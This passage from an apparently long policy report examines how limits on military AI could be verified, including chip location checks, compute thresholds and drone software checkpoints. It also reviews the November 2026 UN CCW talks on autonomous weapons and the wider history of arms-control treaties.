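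A chip could also prove its rough location without an inspector's visit by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Scher and Thiergart thought this method would take two to four years to develop. The check fails if someone steals the secret key that identifies the chip.

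Another of their proposals needs no access to code. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer written questions, but they could not easily train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables and leave cameras behind. Existing equipment would need only minor changes. However, the limit would hamper legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods might get round it.

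Declaring a data centre's location could help an enemy attack it, and Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites showed that data centres can be targets. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

All this could help verify limits on the largest general-purpose models, which militaries may use to plan campaigns or find flaws in enemy software. It would do little to verify limits on drones, since small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

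### Why a compute threshold decays

The simplest rule to monitor would ban training runs above a certain size, or require states to declare them. But size measures effort, and developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of this improvement at about six times a year, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) summarises their finding. If that continues, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ operations after *t* years. The last column shows how many H100-class chips, working at 40 per cent of their top speed, could finish the run in 29 days:

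| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 16,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 460 |

After three years, the run would be too small for the monitoring that Baker and colleagues propose, and faster chips would make this happen sooner.

The rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.22, with a range of 1.54 to 6.75. That figure comes from the falling price of running open-weight models, and the cost of training them may fall at a different rate. After two years, the requirement would be 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations at a rate of 3.22, or 4.2 × 10²⁵ at 1.54.

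How long a threshold is useful also depends on how large a run a state can hide. If the threshold is *T*, the largest hidden run is *u* and efficiency improves *g* times a year, a hidden run can match today's threshold after

*t* = ln(*T* ÷ *u*) ÷ ln *g* years

A thousand hidden chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore provide a delay of 1.9 years if algorithms became six times as efficient each year, 3 years if they became 3.22 times as efficient, and 5 years if their efficiency doubled. If monitors could find any cluster of more than 100 chips, that would add only 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. Slower progress in algorithms would extend the delay much more than better detection would.

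A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is arguably already out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the strongest models had probably exceeded the threshold.

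Negotiators could lower the threshold every year, but it would soon cover university clusters and ordinary businesses, and monitoring them all would be costly and intrusive. They could also limit how well a model performs instead of how much computation is used to train it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. More efficient training lowers the loss, so this limit should become outdated more slowly. But Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. Monitors would also have to test the model itself.

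Limits on training don't restrict how people use a finished model. An army could take a model trained before the agreement, or download one, and improve its answers by using more compute for inference. Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably can't prevent a particular AI capability forever. Monitoring could instead give them enough warning of new capabilities to prepare defences.

### Inspecting the part that controls force

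Mittelsteadt's study, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, addresses the narrower problem of how to show inspectors that AI can't fire a drone's weapons, while keeping the rest of the drone secret. The forbidden program could be anywhere in the software, so earlier thinking assumed that inspectors would need to see all of it. Mittelsteadt proposes dividing the drone into two kinds of zone. Navigation, sensors and the operating system could stay closed, in *quarantine zones*, where inspectors assume that AI may be present. The system that releases the weapon would be in an open *verification zone*.

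The inspector has to find out where an order to fire can come from. If the drone's closed zone can send one, the inspector can't rule out AI control. The drone passes if the order can come only from a human operator through an open channel. A *checkpoint* between the closed and open zones is a program that lets only certain instructions through. For example, it might let the navigation software send coordinates to the weapon but not orders to fire. The checkpoint could be short enough for an inspector to read in full, and designers could keep secret technology out of the open zone.

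To detect later changes, the inspector would calculate a *hash* of the open code. This is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the code, and nobody can reconstruct the code from it. A device on the drone could recalculate and broadcast the hash from time to time. A harmless update would change it too, which is a good reason to keep the open zone small. Manufacturers could then revise the rest of the drone without changing the hash.

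A checkpoint meant to prove that a person ordered an attack works best on a drone that drops a bomb or fires a missile. A small attack drone is itself the weapon and attacks by flying into its target. To prove that a person chose the target, the drone's owner would have to let inspectors examine the guidance software, which is probably what the owner most wants to hide. A checkpoint on the fuse would show only that a person armed the explosive. Inspectors would also need to examine the ground station, since an order that arrives by radio might come from a computer rather than a person.

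Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for AI chips, a quick check that exposes little of the weapon's design. This check has become less useful since he proposed it. Many drones now carry a processor for terminal guidance, which a ban on autonomous attack might allow, and ordinary processors can also run small models.

He presents his ideas as a starting point for engineers. Most current weapons are too interconnected to divide in this way, so armed forces would have to build the zones into new designs. They would also have to accept some loss of speed and a greater risk of hacking.

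### Size, payload and behaviour

States can already verify some limits by satellite, which can measure an uncrewed warship and count its missile tubes without the owner's permission. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) explains that limits on large weapons require less transparency to verify, and expects cheap small satellites to make more agreements possible. A cap on the number of large uncrewed warships would need little new technology and reveal almost nothing beyond what rivals can already see. It would limit how much damage faulty software could do, but it wouldn't reveal what software the ships ran.

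States have also long used payload limits. Since 1987 the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting states, has applied its strictest rules to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Russia's Geran-2 drone flies much further but carries less than a fifth of that weight. A limit low enough to cover it would also affect many civilian aircraft.

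The SALT II treaty of 1979 required some aircraft that did not count as heavy bombers to differ from similar bombers in a way that was both visible and connected to their function. A similar rule for autonomous drones is hard to think of, because remotely piloted drones need the same cameras and motors as autonomous ones.

Governments could also judge machines by their behaviour. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for encounters at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks on each other's ships. Each side relied on what its own crews saw, and officers met every year to discuss incidents. Similar rules could require uncrewed vessels to keep their distance and not fire first. States could introduce such rules now without giving away secrets.

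Observers can see what a machine did, but not whether a person or the software chose the action. A government could therefore order a dangerous manoeuvre and blame the software. Because the evidence comes only after the event, rules on machine behaviour suit repeated minor encounters better than a surprise attack.

A weapon's records could help settle who gave an order, as they might have done with the Kargu-2 in Libya. A state could send its rival a hash of each day's records and reveal the records only in a dispute. The hash would prove that nobody had changed the records since it was sent, but not that they were accurate to begin with.

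### Who would do the inspecting?

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for precedents in an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time and used inspectors from an international institution 4.9 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that report continuously, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

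Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a worldwide AI treaty should have its own inspectorate. It would rely first on continuous data on power use, chip sales and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, because states are reluctant to accuse a country that a great power protects.

Hiring inspectors with AI expertise would be difficult because senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000. The rules would also need frequent revision, since AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical weapons have hardly changed since 1997.

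The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and it counts the mechanisms in treaties without assessing whether they worked. Institutions may use more cameras simply because some of them monitor nuclear plants, where cameras are useful. In an agreement between only the United States and China, each side would probably send its own inspectors, judging by the same data. The database contains ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and sensors, all of them in bilateral treaties.

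Another team at the event scored how strict verification was in 31 agreements, from 0 to 100, using weights they chose themselves (Wan, Miars and colleagues, *Trust but Quantify*). START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, but political conditions explained the exceptions better than danger did. The strictest were mostly American–Soviet or American–Russian agreements, in which both sides could demand tough checks and carry them out.

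### When better monitoring means better spying

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Underground tests needed inspections because seismic instruments could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, but inspectors might also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

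Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses the dispute to show that technology alone can't determine how much verification is enough. If instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year and one was a secret test, inspecting three at random would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would have a 14 per cent chance. Each government was therefore choosing how much doubt and how much spying it could accept.

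Daley expects these problems to form a feedback loop in AI. A state that fears spying limits what monitors may see, which leaves doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite those doubts to demand stricter checks, which reveal more and increase the fear of spying. AI makes the problem worse, because software that can detect a banned training run can also work out a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking reports. A state must also consider what a rival might later learn from stored data with better AI.

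Under Vaynman's idea of *demonstrable control*, an inspected state is more likely to accept monitoring tools if it can prove what they collected. It can fix a camera's position and resolution, for example, but it can't control where a human inspector looks or prove what the inspector remembers. Vaynman rated AI poorly on this point because outsiders can't easily tell what an algorithm extracts from data, and she expected its use in monitoring to make agreements less likely.

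Evidence is hard to separate from secrets even when the inspected party cooperates. Anthropic gave the research group METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If an American company is this cautious about a public report, a Chinese or American government would probably be stricter with a rival's inspectors.

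The history of nuclear test bans is more encouraging than Daley's use of the 1963 ban implies. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for a complete ban. About 300 stations now monitor the world for nuclear explosions. The 1996 treaty has still not entered into force, but Baker found no known major failure in its monitoring. Distant sensors helped because they reduced the need for inspectors on a state's territory. The loop Daley describes is most dangerous where monitors need inside access, as they do for most AI software and, to a lesser extent, for large data centres.

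Daley suggests that the United States and China start by agreeing to declare large training runs in advance, with no limits on AI development. Each would be harder to surprise, and a missed violation would matter less than under a ban. He admits that a country expecting a lasting advantage from secrecy would have little reason to join. Warnings must also arrive during training, because a report is too late once someone has copied the finished model.

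### Would an agreement harm the United States?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would gain from any such treaty because the Communist Party would make sure that China cheated, while American courts and institutions would hold the United States to the terms. They also argue that China is behind in models and chips, so rules that slowed everyone down would give it time to catch up.

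In their view, verification can't correct this imbalance. The same model can write a legal brief or help with a cyberattack without any change that an inspector could see. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They would rather deny China chips, manufacturing equipment, cloud access and expertise while the United States develops AI as fast as possible.

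Unequal openness between the United States and China is a serious concern for verification. An engineer who reported a secret Chinese project would risk far more than an American who spoke to the press, so whistleblower programmes would probably expose more American violations than Chinese ones. Any agreement would need technical checks that worked equally well in both countries.

The historical record is less one-sided than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Baker found that the strongest systems for verifying nuclear arms limits, tests and the spread of weapons had no known major failures. They detected every known attempt at a serious violation, though there were only a few, and a perfectly hidden violation would not appear in the record. Weaker systems did fail. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments responded by making the inspections much stricter.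 These failures support Dodge and Hochberg's objection to weak treaties, but not their claim that verification against a hostile state is almost impossible. Their evidence about China comes from trade agreements, not arms control.

They also treat AI as a single thing. A ban on large training runs would set back the leading country more than a follower, but a promise to announce such runs, or to keep uncrewed ships at a distance, would not slow American research. They are right that a treaty against AI in general would be unworkable, but few verification proposals require one.

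Their alternative also depends on some of the monitoring they dismiss. They say that inspections and ceilings can't work for computing time, yet a blockade works only if officials know where the chips go and who uses them. They themselves cite chip smuggling through Singapore and attempts by Chinese organisations to get access to restricted chips through cloud services. Governments that learned to track chips well enough to deny them to China would have built part of the monitoring a treaty needs. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifying how chips are used could replace some blanket export bans, so that American companies could sell more chips for civilian work.

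Dodge and Hochberg expect Western control over the supply of advanced chips to last five to ten years at best. If they are right, the United States will have less to offer or withhold in negotiations over Chinese inspections once that control fades.

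## What have governments agreed so far?

No treaty limits AI in weapons. Governments have come closest to one in talks on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. On 21 November 2026 they gave a group of experts two years to write an international instrument, but did not decide whether it would be binding. Some governments have also adopted declarations and national policies, which are easier to join and abandon than a treaty.

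The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its restrictions are in separate protocols on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The laser protocol had 111 members in May 2026, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

### From discussion to drafting

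In 2013 the UN investigator Christof Heyns called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, and that November CCW members agreed to discuss them. Diplomats and specialists met informally until December 2016, when the CCW's review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (*Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference*, 2016). In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for what these weapons do.

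Members have since rewritten the group's task several times. The 2021 wording is in CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022) and the 2023 wording is in CCW (2025). The Netherlands' briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls the 2023 wording "a carefully crafted formula".

| Date | What the experts had to produce |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Possible recommendations |
| December 2021 | Possible measures |
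| November 2023 | Elements of an instrument |
| November 2026 | An instrument |

The experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its description of a lethal autonomous weapon is close to the usual definition, but excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. This would leave out most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones but probably cover Israel's Harpy.

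The report also lists non-binding precautions. States should keep these weapons under a responsible human command, limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

This description does not cover decision-support software like Maven. Even a strict treaty based on the description would not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab if, as officials say, people made the final decision.

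### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

Many governments favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a version of this approach in 2021. Its proposal would ban autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons, such as a ship's defences against incoming missiles, would remain legal, with limits on where, for how long and against what they may be used.

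France told a preparatory meeting in September that the experts' report confirms this approach, according to an automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The ICRC judged that the experts had only restated general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on what to ban or restrict. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not get into the final report. Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute. France is right about the structure, but it does not restrict anyone without an agreed list of banned weapons.

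### One objection is enough

The CCW makes decisions by *consensus*, so in practice any member can block a proposal. The rule keeps the major military powers in the talks, since none of them risks being outvoted. India and South Korea value the forum for bringing those powers together. But the rule also lets one determined opponent block the other 127 members, even on procedure. The members' annual meeting in 2025 skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

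The review conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda. Even so, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the conference's president confirmed his main point, that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

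By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that members dispute. On Friday a new draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight, supporters offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the experts would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by 3.30 a.m. neither remained in the draft. Russian delegates had reportedly said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

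### What the experts must do by 2028

The instrument must set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The experts must consider how existing law applies, what would help states follow it, and whether it needs further development. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the members' meeting in 2028. Ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700.

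Members left open the most important question, which is what legal form the instrument should take. The experts must recommend one, including whether members should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The mandate does not require the instrument to ban any weapon. The experts need consensus to adopt their report, so a single state could block a recommendation in 2028. Even if the experts agreed to recommend a protocol, a single state could still block its adoption.

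Nihon Jiji Shimbun compared the decision with the proposals that members had considered:

| Proposal | Type of instrument | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Conference draft | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
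| **Adopted** | **Legal status undecided** | **Report in 2028** | **10 a year** |

### The arguments for and against binding rules

Halfway through the UN conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Most governments at the conference argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria added that the technology was moving too fast for more discussion, and that the law would weaken if each country interpreted it for itself.

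In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding text because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. The United States also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully covers weapons with AI, and saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It agreed that people must keep control of these weapons, but wanted each state to decide how. The United States proposed a written instrument with a deadline, whereas Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Reports often treat the two positions as the same despite this difference.

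Israel also opposed binding rules, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026). In earlier sessions, Israel argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons could make attacks more precise.

The opponents are right that the law already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever weapon an army uses. But that general duty sets no specific limit on how long a drone may search for targets, or over how large an area. The American point about revision is fair, although a treaty can include a procedure for updating its technical rules. The claim that autonomous weapons are safer for civilians still needs evidence. Guidance software used in Ukraine could not tell soldiers from civilians, which supports the ICRC's case for treating weapons that attack people differently from those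 that attack equipment.

### Where China stands

At the December 2021 review conference, China's ambassador Li Song said that countries, "especially great powers", should exercise restraint in developing AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. In *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", but said states should first agree on what the weapons are and which of them to regulate. A month later, in its *Working paper* (2025), China called the CCW the most appropriate forum, insisted on consensus and asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate military needs. In September 2026, China asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

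China therefore supports a treaty in principle but has not committed to a date. Its definition of the weapons it would ban is also very narrow. In a 2022 paper, it called an autonomous weapon unacceptable if it had all five of these features: it was lethal, worked without any human intervention, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately, and could learn in ways that went beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, and any weapon that could be switched off would fall outside the definition. China abstained when a UN committee voted in October 2026 on a call for negotiations. It has not opposed a treaty as openly as Russia has, but its position doesn't yet require it to give up anything.

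### Was the result a breakthrough or a failure?

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said that members had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report that the talks had collapsed. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a significant achievement but of a glass half full or half empty too, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

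These accounts agree on the facts but judge the result by different standards. Thöni compared it with earlier mandates, which required the experts to produce only elements of an instrument. They must now write the whole text, which is some progress. The critics compared the result with what most members had asked for and with UN Secretary-General António Guterres's hope of a binding deal in 2026. By that standard the conference failed, because it did not open treaty negotiations.

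"Elaborate" is also a weaker sign of progress than it may seem, because the 2021 mandate used the same word and did not lead to a treaty. The conference kept the talks from ending, which was a real possibility when members couldn't even adopt an agenda, but it doesn't require any army to change a weapon or a plan. The change in the experts' task was not a breakthrough, and only the attempt to open treaty negotiations collapsed.

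### Resolutions, declarations and national rules

Outside the CCW, governments have accepted several commitments that no court or inspector enforces:

| Instrument | Who supports it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly resolutions | 163 states in the October 2026 committee vote | Not binding; the United States and Russia voted against |
| US-led political declaration on military AI | 58 states by late 2024 | Not binding; China and Russia are outside it |
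| REAIM summit declarations | 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit | Not binding; the United States and China did not sign the latest |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | A political promise with no means of checking it |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | An internal policy that the Pentagon can change |

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can veto its resolutions. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The October 2026 draft called on CCW members to move towards negotiating an instrument. In committee, 163 states voted for it, nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The United States had voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but switched to voting against in 2025. A state can support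 negotiations without accepting any particular rule, so the 163 votes do not show how many states favour a ban.

The US-led declaration of 2023 covers all military uses of AI, including decision-support systems like Maven. States that endorse it promise to test their systems, train the people who use them, review new weapons for legality and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage before other countries joined. The declaration says more than the CCW report about the kind of software that American forces used in Iran, but it lets each government judge its own conduct.

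The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits' principles have become more specific, but the summits have lost the support of the United States and China, the two countries whose forces matter most. Both supported the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed document, including the United States but not China. Neither endorsed the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

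Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting. It does not cover software that might warn of an attack or recommend a response. A month later, Congress wrote into law a US policy that AI must not weaken the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The Lima commitment is probably the easiest of these promises to keep, since no leader has an obvious reason to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

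The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems that people supervise, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military needs. Since the directive is not a statute, the board that Hegseth created in January 2026 to remove obstacles could probably waive parts of it too.

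Other governments have their own policies. Japan, for example, said in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that work entirely without human involvement. Such policies can influence what engineers build and what officers learn, but rivals cannot rely on them because a government can change its own policy at any time.

### 128 agreements since 1817

Weak oversight is common in arms control generally. Wan and colleagues at Uppsala University studied 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and sorted them by how they handle compliance. The strictest give an independent body the right to check what states are doing. Others require states to report on themselves, or only allow members to raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, has no oversight.

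By one count, states made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The study came out of a two-day research event, and its totals depend on how the team classified each treaty. A count of zero for the 2000s is debatable, for example, because the 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its five members to accept international nuclear inspections. Counting agreements also gives a regional pact the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the decline after the 1990s is too steep for one or two reclassified treaties to explain.

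The United States and the Soviet Union put inspectors at each other's missile plants because they did not trust each other, and both thought undetected cheating would be worse than inspections. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable, but their own cases, including this one, suggest that trust matters less than they say.

Given the record so far, states are unlikely to agree soon to a treaty on autonomous weapons that includes inspectors. A new CCW protocol would probably resemble the one on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors. But autonomous weapons are much more useful than blinding lasers, so an unverified ban on them would be harder to maintain.

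### Should supporters leave the consensus forum?

Some campaigners and former officers want supporters of a treaty to negotiate one outside the CCW. The usual model is the Convention on Cluster Munitions. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians for years. When CCW members could not agree to negotiate a ban, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007.

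Wan and colleagues identify four differences between the talks that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions and those held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In the cluster munitions talks, governments committed themselves to the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. They finished the text in May 2008 and began signing it that December.

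The Convention on Cluster Munitions has more than 110 members, but the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine never joined. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023. Iran, another non-member, fired missiles with cluster warheads at Israel in June 2025. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

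Members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million small bombs. The treaty also seems to have had some effect outside its membership. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster munitions, citing falling orders and the political climate. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty made using the weapons damaging to a country's reputation. If so, the prospect of that damage did not stop armies that thought they needed them.

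A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to apply. Investigators can tell from unexploded bomblets what an army used, and inspectors can watch a stockpile being destroyed, but they can seldom get such proof from drones and their software. The treaty could also stop members from supplying technology for banned weapons, though ordinary electronic parts would be hard to control.

Supporters of binding rules also disagree about whether to negotiate outside the CCW. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them out of the CCW, because competing forums could deepen divisions. China also prefers the CCW. Panama doubted that more expert meetings without a mandate to negotiate were worth the money, and proposed cutting them to five days if members renewed the old mandate. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would therefore probably start with fewer than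 98 members.

The Arms Trade Treaty is a more encouraging precedent. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it at a UN conference. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. But the treaty regulates arms sales and does not require any army to give up a weapon. A majority of the General Assembly backed a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state joined it.

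Leaving the consensus forum is therefore a reasonable way to set rules for the states that want them, and for companies that sell to those states. It would not restrain American, Russian or Israeli forces soon, and Ukraine is unlikely to accept limits that Russia rejects. But waiting until 2028 is also risky, since armies may depend on these weapons by then. Supporters could start drafting their own treaty while the experts meet in Geneva, since the CCW does not prevent it.
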